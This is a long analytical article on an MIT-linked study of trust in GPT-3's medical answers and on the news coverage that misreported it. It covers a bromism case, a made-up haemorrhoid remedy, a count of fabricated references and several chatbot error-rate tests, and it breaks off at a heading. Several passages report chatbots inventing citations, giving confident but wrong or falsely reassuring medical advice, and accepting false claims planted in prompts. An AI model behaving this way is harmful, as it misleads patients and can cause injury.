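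The problem persists. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Of these, 39 used stronger causal language than the paper's abstract. Their method is crude because it scores words such as "increase" and "effect" as causal wherever they occur.

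Chatbots can also add exaggeration. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by language models as in summaries by people. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

No MIT press release about the study of medical advice has been found, and MIT Media Lab lists none on the project's updates page. In any case, Sumner and colleagues' method would miss the problems described above, because it uses the journal article as the baseline. They acknowledge that many articles already contain exaggeration, so their figures are probably too low.

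In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) checked the abstracts, press releases and news coverage of 70 trials of medical treatments for "spin", meaning reporting that overemphasises a treatment's benefits. They found spin in the conclusions of 28 abstracts. Of the press releases for those 28 trials, 26 also contained spin, compared with 7 of the other 42. News stories covered 41 of the trials, including 17 with spin in the abstract. For 16 of those 17, the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news.

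These numbers are small, and judging spin is partly subjective. Two reviewers working independently agreed only moderately. Spin in abstracts is common in other samples, too. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 reports of heart trials whose main result was not significant. It found spin in the conclusions of 48% of their abstracts.

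Yavchitz and colleagues counted several kinds of spin, including treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. Shekar and colleagues come close to this when they write that low-accuracy AI answers performed "very similarly" to doctors' answers. The sentence about experts is a clearer error, but a reporter could discover it only by reading past the abstract to the physicians' ratings.

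## What the January 2026 stories said

NewsBytes published its story on 25 January 2026. The text of the New York Post, Greek and Gulf articles on the study was not available, so it is unclear whether they contain the same mistakes.

The NewsBytes story's main claim is that people trust medical advice from AI more than advice from doctors. The blind ratings of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers give this claim some support, but the story treats approval of a text as trust in AI. It also makes several mistakes about how the study worked and mentions two injuries unrelated to the study.

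### Experts, lay people and "like ChatGPT"

NewsBytes counts experts among the 300 participants, but all 300 were lay people recruited online. The experts were ten physicians outside that number.

Readers could easily make this mistake because Shekar and colleagues mention experts in the abstract without saying that these experts were separate from the 300. One clue is that the abstract's opening sentence, as MIT Media Lab reproduces it, describes the study as being about how "nonexperts" perceive and evaluate AI's medical answers.

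The mistake makes the study look like a large test of doctors' judgement as well as the public's. Ten physicians from two universities can sort a set of answers by quality, but their ratings are weak evidence about doctors in general.

NewsBytes also reports that neither experts nor lay people could tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. In the first experiment, the team asked lay people to guess who wrote each answer, but it never asked the physicians to.

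Physicians who did not know the source marked GPT-3's answers less harshly than those who did. This suggests that they either did not recognise the answers as GPT-3's or recognised them and did not share the other physicians' doubts. NewsBytes may have guessed right about the experts, but its claim was not a finding of the study.

The study's answers came from GPT-3, which NewsBytes described as a model "like ChatGPT". This is loosely true, since both are language models made by OpenAI, but a reader in January 2026 would have pictured the newer chatbot on their own phone. ChatGPT also lets users add details or question a doubtful answer, which the study's format did not allow.

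Describing GPT-3 as "like ChatGPT" could mislead readers in either direction. Newer chatbots make fewer medical errors than GPT-3 did, so the study's share of low-accuracy answers is probably too high for them. They also write more fluently, so people may be even less likely to notice the errors that remain. The study cannot show how these two changes balance out, and the comparison to ChatGPT obscures that uncertainty.

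NewsBytes also names the wrong journal. The August 2025 article made the same mistake, but it is an easy one to make, so NewsBytes did not necessarily copy that article.

### The man with the supposed haemorrhoid

The first injury NewsBytes describes is to a man who tied rubber bands round a haemorrhoid on a chatbot's advice. VICE reports what is evidently the same case, but with different details. In its version, a man in Morocco asked ChatGPT about a cauliflower-like growth near his anus. The chatbot mentioned haemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation, which he tried to do himself with a thread. He ended up in hospital in agony, and doctors there found that the growth was a three-centimetre genital wart.

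In elastic ligation, a doctor slips a tight rubber ring over the base of a haemorrhoid to cut off its blood supply, and the tissue dies and falls off. The rubber bands in the NewsBytes version may come from the name of the procedure rather than from anything the man did. Doctors use ligation on haemorrhoids inside the rectum, where there is little feeling, but the skin outside is very sensitive, which would explain the pain.

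In this account, the chatbot was clearly wrong to suggest haemorrhoids for a growth whose cauliflower-like surface is typical of genital warts. Its second suggestion, ligation, is harder to judge. Ligation is a standard treatment for haemorrhoids when a doctor does it, but VICE does not report whether ChatGPT told the man to do it himself, warned him against trying, or advised him to see a doctor. Any of these would affect how much the chatbot was to blame for his injury.

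The evidence is also secondhand. VICE names the medical journals that published two of its other cases, but gives no source for this one.

### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

The second injury is much better documented. Doctors described it in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 5 August 2025 in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. Bromism is poisoning by bromide, a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt.

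The patient was 60 and had no history of mental illness. He came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

His blood tests had already given the doctors a clue. The laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors can check such a result by working out the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the levels of chloride and bicarbonate:

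141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive, so the chloride reading was probably false. The laboratory's usual chloride test reads too high when the blood contains a lot of bromide. The doctors consulted poison control specialists, ruled out other causes and concluded that bromism was the most likely explanation. A separate test eventually showed 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference range.

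As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to try removing chloride from his diet instead. After reading in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, he used sodium bromide, bought on the internet, in place of salt for three months. The doctors add that the chatbot's answer probably referred to "other purposes, such as cleaning".

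The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know exactly what it told him. They inferred from the dates alone that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its suggestions included bromide. The reply mentioned that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

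The doctors consider this a failing, because a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt. The criticism is fair if the man told ChatGPT that he meant to eat the substitute. But the doctors' own question, as they describe it, was about chloride in general, and bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry or cleaning products. Their test makes it believable that ChatGPT brought up bromide, but does not show that it recommended eating it. A warning would have been sensible either way.

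Bromism is also much older than chatbots. In the early 20th century, many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide, and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. It became rare after US regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. The case report mentions recent poisonings from dietary supplements, sedatives and too much dextromethorphan, a cough medicine. The man bought his bromide online, and at least part of the idea to take it was his own.

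News stories left out much of this uncertainty. Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks* reports that the man wanted to cut down on table salt and that the AI "recommended" sodium bromide. That article is about the poisoning and is not one of the Gulf stories about the MIT study. VICE likewise writes that ChatGPT told the man to replace table salt with sodium bromide. The case report supports neither version. Gulf News also shortens the journal's name to that of the better-known Annals of Internal Medicine, much as other outlets did with NEJM AI.

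Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* is more careful and explains that the chatbot's exact words are unknown. When its reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Psychiatric Times (2025) criticised the New York Post's headline on the poisoning as sensationalised. It complained that AI had "stole[n] the stage" from the hallucinations, which matter more to a psychiatrist who may see another such patient.

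### Why the injuries are not part of the study's evidence

Shekar and colleagues had finished their experiments by June 2023, more than two years before the bromide report appeared. Both injured men used ChatGPT and, unlike the study's participants, had a personal stake in the answer.

The injuries would not support the NewsBytes headline even as separate evidence. To show that someone trusts AI more than doctors, an account has to include a doctor's advice that the person ignored or valued less, and neither account does. The man who took bromide did go against ordinary nutrition advice, but he already wanted to remove chloride from his diet when he turned to ChatGPT.

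Single cases also don't show how often such injuries happen. Doctors write up patients who are unusual or instructive, so they have little reason to write up someone whom a chatbot sensibly sent to a clinic. Two published injuries among the very large number of people who ask chatbots about their health could mean that such injuries are rare, or that most are never published.

The cases do offer evidence of behaviour. The study recorded only whether people said they would follow an answer, while these two men acted on what they had read, or on what they took it to mean. NewsBytes could reasonably have mentioned them for that reason, as long as readers could see that they came from outside the study.

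Another of VICE's cases is closer to what worried the MIT team, because the patient accepted a plausible, reassuring answer and put off seeing a doctor. A Swiss man developed double vision after heart surgery. When it returned, he asked ChatGPT, which told him that such side effects "usually improve on their own". He waited, and had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. VICE claims that immediate care could have prevented the attack. But double vision can itself be a symptom of one, so the wait may have delayed the diagnosis rather than caused the attack.

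VICE also reports the haemorrhoid and bromide cases together, next to a remark by Darren Lebl, a doctor at the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York, that about a quarter of the AI recommendations patients bring in are made up. VICE credits the remark to the New York Post and does not mention the MIT study. NewsBytes may have found the two cases in the same place, but the overlap alone does not show this, since both cases are memorable and VICE's account of the haemorrhoid case does not mention the rubber bands.

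The table compares the claims in the NewsBytes story with the study. None of the claims comes from the abstract alone, although the mistake about experts may have started there.

| Claim in NewsBytes | Origin | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| People trust AI's medical advice more than doctors' | Results, but overstated | Blind raters found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy than forum doctors' replies |
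| The study had 300 participants | Results | Three groups of 100, before screening |
| The 300 included experts | Added | All 300 were lay people, and the ten physicians were separate |
| Lay people could not tell AI's answers from doctors' | Results | Their guesses were about as good as chance |
| Experts could not tell them apart either | Added | The team never asked the physicians to guess |
| The model was "like ChatGPT" | Added | It was a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT |
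| The journal (wrongly named) | Added | The paper appeared in NEJM AI |
| A man tied rubber bands round a haemorrhoid | Added | In VICE's account he used a thread, and the growth was a wart |
| A man poisoned himself with sodium bromide | Added | The poisoning is well documented, but ChatGPT's exact words are unknown |

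## The claim that one in four AI medical answers is wrong

The MIT study contains no figure of one in four. Shekar and colleagues classed 84 of GPT-3's 150 answers (56%) as high-accuracy and 66 (44%) as low-accuracy. They divided the 66 into 53 "medium" answers (35.3% of all answers) and 13 "poor" ones (8.7%).

Counting only the poor answers as wrong gives an error rate of about 9%, and counting the whole low-accuracy group gives 44%. To get one in four from these data, a reader would have to count 37 or 38 answers as wrong, which is all 13 poor answers and a little under half of the medium ones. The researchers set no cutoff within the medium group.

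### What the physicians' marks can show

The gap between 9% and 44% is made up entirely of medium answers, so the meaning of "medium" matters. Each "yes" earned 3 points, each "maybe" 2 and each "no" 1, and an answer needed 10 points to count as high-accuracy. Medium answers scored below 10 but above the poor ones. The table lists every combination of "yes", "maybe" and "no" that gives a total near 10.

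| Total | Marks without a "no" | Marks with a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (high) | Two "yes", two "maybe" | Three "yes", one "no" (not high under the written rule) |
| 9 (low) | One "yes", three "maybe" | Two "yes", one "maybe", one "no" |
| 8 (low) | Four "maybe" | One "yes", two "maybe", one "no"; or two "yes", two "no" |
| 7 (low) | Not possible | Three "maybe", one "no"; or one "yes", one "maybe", two "no" |

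An answer can score 8 or 9 points without a single "no". If all four physicians chose "maybe", none of them marked anything in the answer as inaccurate, so calling it wrong treats their doubt as a finding of error. The percentages don't show how many of the 53 medium answers were like this, and others may well have contained mistakes.

The written rule excludes any answer with a "no" from the high-accuracy group, even one with three "yes" marks and 10 points. The share of answers with at least one "no" would also be a reasonable error rate, and it would not count answers whose worst mark was a "maybe".

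Even the 44% depends on who rated the answers, since the physicians who did not know the source were much more generous. The team took equal numbers of questions from six areas of medicine, regardless of how often people ask about each, so the overall rate is not the rate a typical HealthTap user would have seen. Only 13 answers were poor, so with another 150 questions of the same kind, the share of poor answers could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 14%.

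### Where the quarter probably came from

In its story on the MIT study, NewsBytes quotes Darren Lebl, research service chief of spine surgery at the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York, as saying that about a quarter of AI's recommendations were made up. Lebl had no part in the study, but a reader could easily take the figure for one of its findings.

Lebl made the remark to the New York Post. The fullest version is on When AI Goes Wrong, a website that collects failures of AI. In it, Lebl describes patients who challenge their doctors with something from a program such as ChatGPT. He complains that this is not necessarily a scientific recommendation "with an actual publication behind it", and adds, "About a quarter of them were … made up." It is unclear when he gave the interview or what the ellipsis replaces.

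"Them" could mean the recommendations or the publications behind them. The past tense "were" suggests a completed count, since a doctor describing what patients usually bring in would more naturally say "are". VICE changed the verb to "are" and dropped the mention of publications, so its version reads as a general estimate of how much of AI's medical advice is invented.

*When AI Goes Wrong* prints the remark directly below the haemorrhoid case. NewsBytes and VICE also include both, so all three accounts probably come from the Post, directly or through one another.

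Lebl had published a count that fits the one-in-four figure, as last author of *The double-edged sword of generative AI* (Altorfer, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested how well two free chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answered questions about treating the spine. They put 33 questions from North American Spine Society guidelines to both chatbots, compared the answers with the guidelines, and checked whether the references the chatbots gave were real. Of 254 references, 193 were authentic and 61 (24.0%) were fabricated.

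The paper appeared online in March 2025, ten months before the NewsBytes story. Its figure matches Lebl's, and it concerns the problem he complained about, recommendations without a real publication behind them. It is therefore the most likely source of his one-in-four claim, but this is an inference, since none of the accounts of the interview mentions the paper. Hospital for Special Surgery's *Darren R. Lebl, MD, MBA* also lists a prize-winning talk from June 2025 on AI and medical guidance, by many of the same researchers. Lebl may have had that talk in mind, or he may have been estimating from his own patients.

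The "one in four" framing may have grown out of Lebl's remark, though this is a further inference. The remark is the only known mention of a quarter in the January coverage, and changing "made up" to "wrong" is a small change of wording.

If the paper is the source, the figure lost most of its original meaning when it was repeated. The researchers counted references rather than recommendations. They based their prompts on professional guidelines, while Lebl was talking about what patients bring to their doctors. He named ChatGPT as his example, but the 254 references came from Claude and Gemini.

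The blurring starts in the paper's abstract, where the researchers conclude that nearly a quarter of the references were "inauthentic or nonscientific". But the fabricated references alone make up 24%. Six of the authentic references came from insurance company websites and five from newspaper websites, which are hardly scientific sources. Adding these 11 brings the share to 28%.

### Why a made-up reference is not a wrong answer

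Counting fake references doesn't measure how many AI medical answers are wrong. A chatbot might correctly tell someone with a stiff back that most back pain gets better within weeks, but cite an article that doesn't exist. Chatbots also sometimes cite a real article and misreport its findings.

In the spine study, the researchers scored the answers separately, on a five-point scale of agreement with the guidelines. The average was 3.5, which they considered acceptable. The standard deviation was 1.1, so some answers must have been well below average, but the researchers did not conclude that a quarter of the advice was wrong. They objected to using the chatbots in clinics mainly because of the references.

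The share of references that were fabricated can also differ from the share of answers that contained one. Two chatbots each answered 33 questions, giving 66 answers with about four references each. The 61 fabricated references, about a quarter of the total, could have been spread over nearly all of those answers, or most of them could have been in just a few.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, described a test of older models that shows how much a result can depend on what is counted. The researchers put 1,200 questions to five models, broke each response into statements, and checked each statement against the sources the model had given. For a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, up to 30% of statements were not supported by any of its sources, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. A journalist could have reported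 either "three in ten" or "one in two", but neither would be the share of responses that were wrong, because an unsupported statement can still be true.

In the same test, searching the web first eliminated invalid web addresses, while four of the five models invented a significant share of theirs. Lebl's complaint was about this kind of failure, so it may apply less to chatbots that search the web. But in comments published by the Royal College of Surgeons of England (2026), three doctors who had studied chatbots for surgical patients warned that some still produce references that "simply don't exist". They nevertheless called the chatbots a fantastic starting point for patients who want to understand their condition.

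Fabricated references cause additional harm. A patient who sees a journal and year cited has more reason to believe the advice, and a doctor may have to spend part of an appointment finding out that the article doesn't exist.

### Whether one in four is right by other evidence

The January claim could still be roughly true, even if it began as a misreading. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports a study in which physicians found 76.2% of chatbots' answers to everyday health questions accurate, which leaves 23.8% that were not. Yesil (2026), in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, gives an error rate of nearly 24% and evidently relies on the same study, since the file name of the article's picture repeats Penn State's headline. The 23.8% is close to the 24.0% of fabricated references only by coincidence. The researchers presented the Penn State results in June 2026,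 so they cannot be the source of the January figure.

Penn State's figure is at least about answers, but they came from a contest. Researchers invited staff and students to a "Diagnose-a-thon", where 34 people submitted 212 prompts about real or imaginary health problems, along with the replies. Nine physicians rated the replies for accuracy and possible harm. Eight prizes went to the entries with the most accurate information, and one to the reply most likely to cause harm. Some entrants were presumably trying to get a good answer and others a dangerous one, whereas people at home aren't competing for a prize. Even without this problem, a sample of 212 replies would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

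Accuracy also varied with the subject and wording of the prompts. The chatbots did best on obstetrics and gynaecology and on ear, nose and throat problems, and worst on internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. Replies were more accurate when prompts were very specific, and when they were 60 to 250 characters long. A contest with more dermatology questions, or with vaguer prompts, would probably have produced a higher error rate from the same chatbots.

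The researchers also say the error rate is roughly double that of human physicians. Penn State does not mention any doctors answering the contest's prompts, so the comparison apparently uses error rates from other questions. It is weak evidence that a doctor would have made half as many mistakes on these 212 prompts.

Other tests gave very different results. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) summarises an audit of 250 answers from five popular chatbots, published in the journal BMJ Open. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes an experiment in which lay people used chatbots to diagnose the patients in written medical scenarios. Medical Brief, a South African news site, reports that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York tested whether models repeat false medical claims researchers planted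 in their prompts.

| Test | Models | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B | Contest entrants' health questions | Answer not accurate | 24% |
| BMJ Open audit (epocrates) | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Grok | Topics including nutrition and stem cells | Answer "problematic" | About half |
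| The same audit | The same | The same | Answer "highly problematic" | Nearly a fifth |
| Full scenarios (AAFP) | Several chatbots | Complete written cases | Condition not identified | 5% |
| Lay users (AAFP) | The same | The same cases, in users' own words | Condition not identified | 66% |
| Planted claims (Medical Brief) | 20 models | Hospital notes, Reddit myths, simulated cases | False claim accepted | 32% on average |

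The BMJ Open audit looks the most alarming of the tests that judged answers to ordinary health questions, but "problematic" is a broad term. epocrates describes the chatbots' guidance as misleading or incomplete, and an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. The audit also covered subjects such as stem cell therapies and performance supplements, on which the internet is full of bad advice. An error rate for those subjects probably overstates the rate for questions about a cough or a sprained ankle. In Houston (2026), *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, the Irish Times led with the narrower figure, that a fifth of the answers were highly problematic. It could also have accurately reported that half were problematic. The narrow figure is a little below one in four and the broad one is about double that, much as with GPT-3's poor and low-accuracy answers.

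The experiment with lay users is the best evidence that AI has no single error rate, because it used the same chatbots and medical cases throughout. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenario, but the share fell to 34% when participants described it in conversation. People often left out information that the chatbot needed, and small changes in emphasis or wording could lead to very different advice. Participants with a chatbot did no better than a control group with a search engine.

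It isn't obvious who made the mistake in those conversations. If a user mentions a headache but not the stiff neck that goes with it, a chatbot may give a reasonable answer and still miss meningitis. A physician marking that answer against the question might write "yes", while a researcher who knows the whole case would record a failure. Shekar and colleagues' physicians marked answers against the question, so their figures leave out any harm caused by a badly put question.

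A chatbot can also identify a condition correctly and still give the wrong advice. With the full scenarios, the chatbots nearly always identified the condition but recommended the right course of action only 56% of the time. In live use, they recommended it 44% of the time. Better information from the user therefore improved diagnosis greatly but only modestly improved the advice, which is what a patient acts on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar pattern for diagnosis from a study of 29 cases in JAMA Network Open, in which models did well once they had more complete information.

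The Mount Sinai researchers instead measured whether a model challenges a falsehood in the prompt. This matters to someone who has picked up a myth online and asks a chatbot about it, but most questions don't contain a planted falsehood, so the 32% doesn't measure how often models are wrong in ordinary use. It is also an average over 20 models whose results varied widely. The weakest accepted more than 60% of the false claims, and a sample with fewer weak models would have had a lower average.

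A chatbot can also identify a condition correctly but misjudge its urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers concluded that the service may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. Such an answer could contain no false statement and still be the most dangerous one in the sample.

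An error rate of one in four is possible for some chatbots on some questions, and it was the rate in Penn State's contest. The figure has no good support as a claim about AI medical answers in general, and an article that uses it should at least name the models and say what counted as wrong.

### How much the age of the model matters

GPT-3's results are a poor guide to any chatbot that people used in 2026. The version in the study was already old when Shekar and colleagues submitted their paper. They mention in the preprint that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had beaten the pass mark on practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. That score shows that a much stronger model existed before the study was published, but it doesn't guarantee good answers to a vague question on a forum, because exam questions supply all the relevant facts.

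The later tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Penn State's contestants could choose ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, or Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. The results came out in 2026 but describe models from 2024 and earlier. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a method close to that of the study Lebl worked on. It compared the two models' answers to 121 questions about spinal fractures with the North American Spine Society's guidelines. These models dated from 2025, and the paper came out in July 2026. None of the tests described here covers a model released in late 2026.

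Newer models are much better at medical questions, so a current one would very probably get fewer "no" marks than GPT-3 did on the same 150 questions, though it is hard to say how many fewer. Many of the "maybe" marks may have come from questions that left out something about the patient, and a short answer to those would still be marked "maybe", whatever its source. A newer chatbot can ask for the missing detail. If it does, this could help with the trouble that lay users had in the scenario experiment.

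Shekar and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge these systems, because what people do with a wrong answer also matters. A language model's output is partly random, so it is hard to know in advance which answers will be false, and a false answer can sound as confident as a true one. Having an expert check the answers is not always feasible. This argument does not depend on GPT-3's error rate and applies to any newer model that still makes some mistakes. If GPT-3's doubtful answers already convinced most readers, the mistakes of a more fluent model should be at least as hard to spot.

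The argument is sound up to a point, but a lower error rate limits the harm. Participants in the blind experiment accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid. At that rate, if 44 of every 100 answers are doubtful, readers would accept about 38 of them. If a newer chatbot gave only five doubtful answers in 100 and wrote so well that readers accepted all five, they would be worse at spotting errors but would believe far fewer of them. The total harm would grow only if many more people used chatbots for medical advice, or if they asked about more serious things.

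Both may be happening, and a reliable chatbot also gives its users less reason to check what it tells them. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, discusses a study of AI explanations in the diagnosis of skin disease, published in Nature Medicine in August, which found that the explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently. The department describes doctors having to untangle a patient's "misplaced certainty" before they can reach the real diagnosis, and suggests that they build on what the patient and the AI have already explored.

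## The claim that people trust AI's errors over doctors' truth

This framing combines four claims: that the AI answers were wrong, that the doctors' answers were true, that participants preferred the wrong answers, and that they were trusting AI. The last claim depends on the third experiment, the only one in which Shekar and colleagues told participants where the answers came from.

### Errors and truth

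GPT-3's low-accuracy answers were doubtful but not necessarily false, and only 13 of the 66 were "poor". If the 30 that participants saw were typical of the 66, about six were poor, and some of the others may have contained smaller mistakes. Participants may have spotted the worst answers and sensibly accepted the rest, or accepted all 30 alike. The averages are consistent with either possibility, and Shekar and colleagues report no separate ratings for the poor answers.

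The doctors' answers have the opposite problem, because the team took these short forum posts without selecting them for accuracy. The three physicians who knew the source gave the doctors' replies an average of 8.12 out of 9 for accuracy, but the scores varied much more than GPT-3's (a standard deviation of 1.58, against 0.90). No reply could score above 9, so a spread that wide requires some low scores. For example, three-quarters of the replies could have scored 9 while the rest averaged about 5. The team would have classed an AI answer with 5 points from three physicians as low-accuracy.

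The 30 answers from doctors that participants saw therefore probably included a few that physicians doubted. A participant who rated a doubtful AI answer above one of those was not choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

### 87 answers in 100 against 81

In the blind ratings, participants judged 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. This looks like a small preference for AI, but it might not appear with a different set of answers.

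If two of the doctors' 30 answers were so garbled that every reader rejected them, those two alone would lower the doctors' figure by almost seven points, which is more than GPT-3's lead.

A statistical test has to allow for this kind of luck. If the 600 or so ratings were independent, the gap would have a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. Shekar and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between answers and between raters, gives a p-value of 0.28. So even if people in general accepted the two kinds of answer equally often, an experiment of this size would produce a gap at least this wide more than a quarter of the time.

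The result also does not show that people accept the two kinds equally often. The reported p-value is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 5 points in the doctors' favour to about 17 points in GPT-3's. To demonstrate equality, researchers decide in advance what gap would be too small to matter, perhaps three points, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. The MIT team set no such margin, and its data were too imprecise to meet a strict one.

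The word "over" also suggests that participants chose between a doctor and an AI, but none were given that choice. Researchers could offer it by showing the same people both replies to the question about lung surgery, on which the doctor and GPT-3 disagreed, and asking which they would follow.

### Experiment 3: the same answers with a named source

The third experiment had 100 new participants, all of whom passed the screening. Each read ten answers from the same set of 90 and answered the same questions as the people in the blind experiment. This time, a line at the start of the survey attributed the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor assisted by AI. Each person saw one of these labels, chosen at random, and it applied to all ten answers regardless of who had written them. With an even split, about 33 people would have seen each label.

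Each cell in the table gives three averages, in the order "doctor", "AI" and "doctor assisted by AI".

| Measure | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.16 / 4.01 / 3.90 | 4.65 / 4.37 / 4.51 | 4.44 / 4.27 / 4.39 |
| Valid (share answering yes) | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.15 / 3.87 / 3.75 | 4.55 / 4.10 / 4.10 | 4.09 / 3.93 / 4.01 |
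| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.73 / 3.63 / 3.61 | 4.23 / 3.96 / 3.91 | 3.61 / 3.65 / 3.68 |
| Would need more information (1–5) | 3.78 / 3.96 / 3.84 | 3.30 / 3.75 / 3.60 | 3.69 / 3.94 / 4.04 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.85 / 3.73 / 3.70 | 4.14 / 3.93 / 4.00 | 3.69 / 3.69 / 3.83 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.48 / 3.58 / 3.59 | 3.74 / 3.64 / 3.67 | 3.49 / 3.62 / 3.83 |

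The labels made a significant difference only to trustworthiness, and only for two kinds of answer. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" (p = 0.013) or "doctor assisted by AI" (p = 0.010). They also trusted the doctors' own answers more when they were labeled "doctor" than "doctor assisted by AI" (p = 0.021), but the difference between "doctor" and "AI" was not significant (p = 0.20). For low-accuracy AI answers, the label made no significant difference (p = 0.49).

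Participants gave all three kinds of answer their highest average trustworthiness ratings when they thought a doctor had written them. This runs against the headline, because if people trusted AI more than doctors, the "AI" label should have raised trust in the same text.

The table also includes ratings of correctly labelled answers, which are closer to real life, where people usually know whether they are reading a doctor's words or a chatbot's. With correct labels, doctors' answers averaged 4.15 for trustworthiness, high-accuracy AI answers 4.10, and low-accuracy AI answers 3.93. GPT-3's high-accuracy answers did not have the clear lead in trustworthiness that they had in the blind ratings, but they were still ahead of doctors' answers on validity, at 95% against 86%. Shekar and colleagues report no test of these differences, and each average comes from a small group of different people,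 so the figures are only a rough guide.

The effect of the labels is uncertain. The team tested eight questions for each of three kinds of answer, or 24 tests. (The eighth question, not shown in the table, was whether participants understood the health question.) Even if labels never mattered, about one of the 24 tests would come out significant by luck, and two did. A strict correction for 24 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, and the stronger result had one of 0.004. Still, both results concern trustworthiness, where a label should matter most. Reis and colleagues also found lower ratings for advice that people believed involved AI, in a sample more than 20 times as large. The preference for a doctor is therefore probably real, though its size is unclear.

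Shekar and colleagues go further and describe a "synergistic effect", in which labelling an AI's answer as a doctor's raises trust only when the answer is accurate. Answers labelled "doctor" scored 0.45 points higher for trust than those labelled "AI" when accuracy was high, and 0.16 points higher when it was low. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but that does not show that the label's effect depends on accuracy. The team would have needed to test the difference between 0.45 and 0.16 directly, and with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

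The survey's wording may be another reason the labels had so little effect on participants' willingness to follow the advice. The last three questions still began with an instruction to imagine asking their doctor, even when participants had just been told that AI wrote the responses. Some participants may also have forgotten the label by the tenth answer. The team used an attention check but does not mention whether it covered the label.

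The "doctor assisted by AI" label did no better than "AI" alone. This surprised the researchers, who had hoped to combine the appeal of both. Other evidence suggests that people rate doctors lower for using AI. *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) describes an experiment in which potential patients rated physicians who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than physicians who did not mention it. The ratings were lower even when the AI did only administrative work.

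### What survives of the claim

Participants in the first experiment could not tell GPT-3's answers from the doctors', and nothing in the later experiments casts doubt on that.

The finding that lay people did not reliably mark down doubtful answers also holds up, and the third experiment strengthens it. Averaged over the three labels, participants accepted as valid 95% of high-accuracy AI answers, 88% of low-accuracy AI answers and 83% of doctors' answers. In the blind experiment, the figures were 95%, 87% and 81%. Two separate groups produced almost the same figures, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to who took part, but it could still be due to which answers the team picked, because both groups read from the same 90.

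Readers also seem to notice something wrong with the doubtful answers, since both groups rated them slightly lower than the high-accuracy ones. But this did little to protect readers, who still accepted nearly nine in ten of them.

Telling participants that AI had written the answers did little to make them more skeptical. Those who saw the "AI" label judged 88% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, about the same as in the blind experiment. For all three kinds of answer, they were somewhat more inclined to look for more information than those who saw the "doctor" label, but none of these differences was significant. Labeling an answer as AI-written may make people slightly more careful, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on such labels.

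News outlets could accurately have said in their headlines that people often accept doubtful AI answers to medical questions, even when told that AI wrote them. That finding is worrying even without the comparison with doctors.

### The participants and their imaginary illnesses

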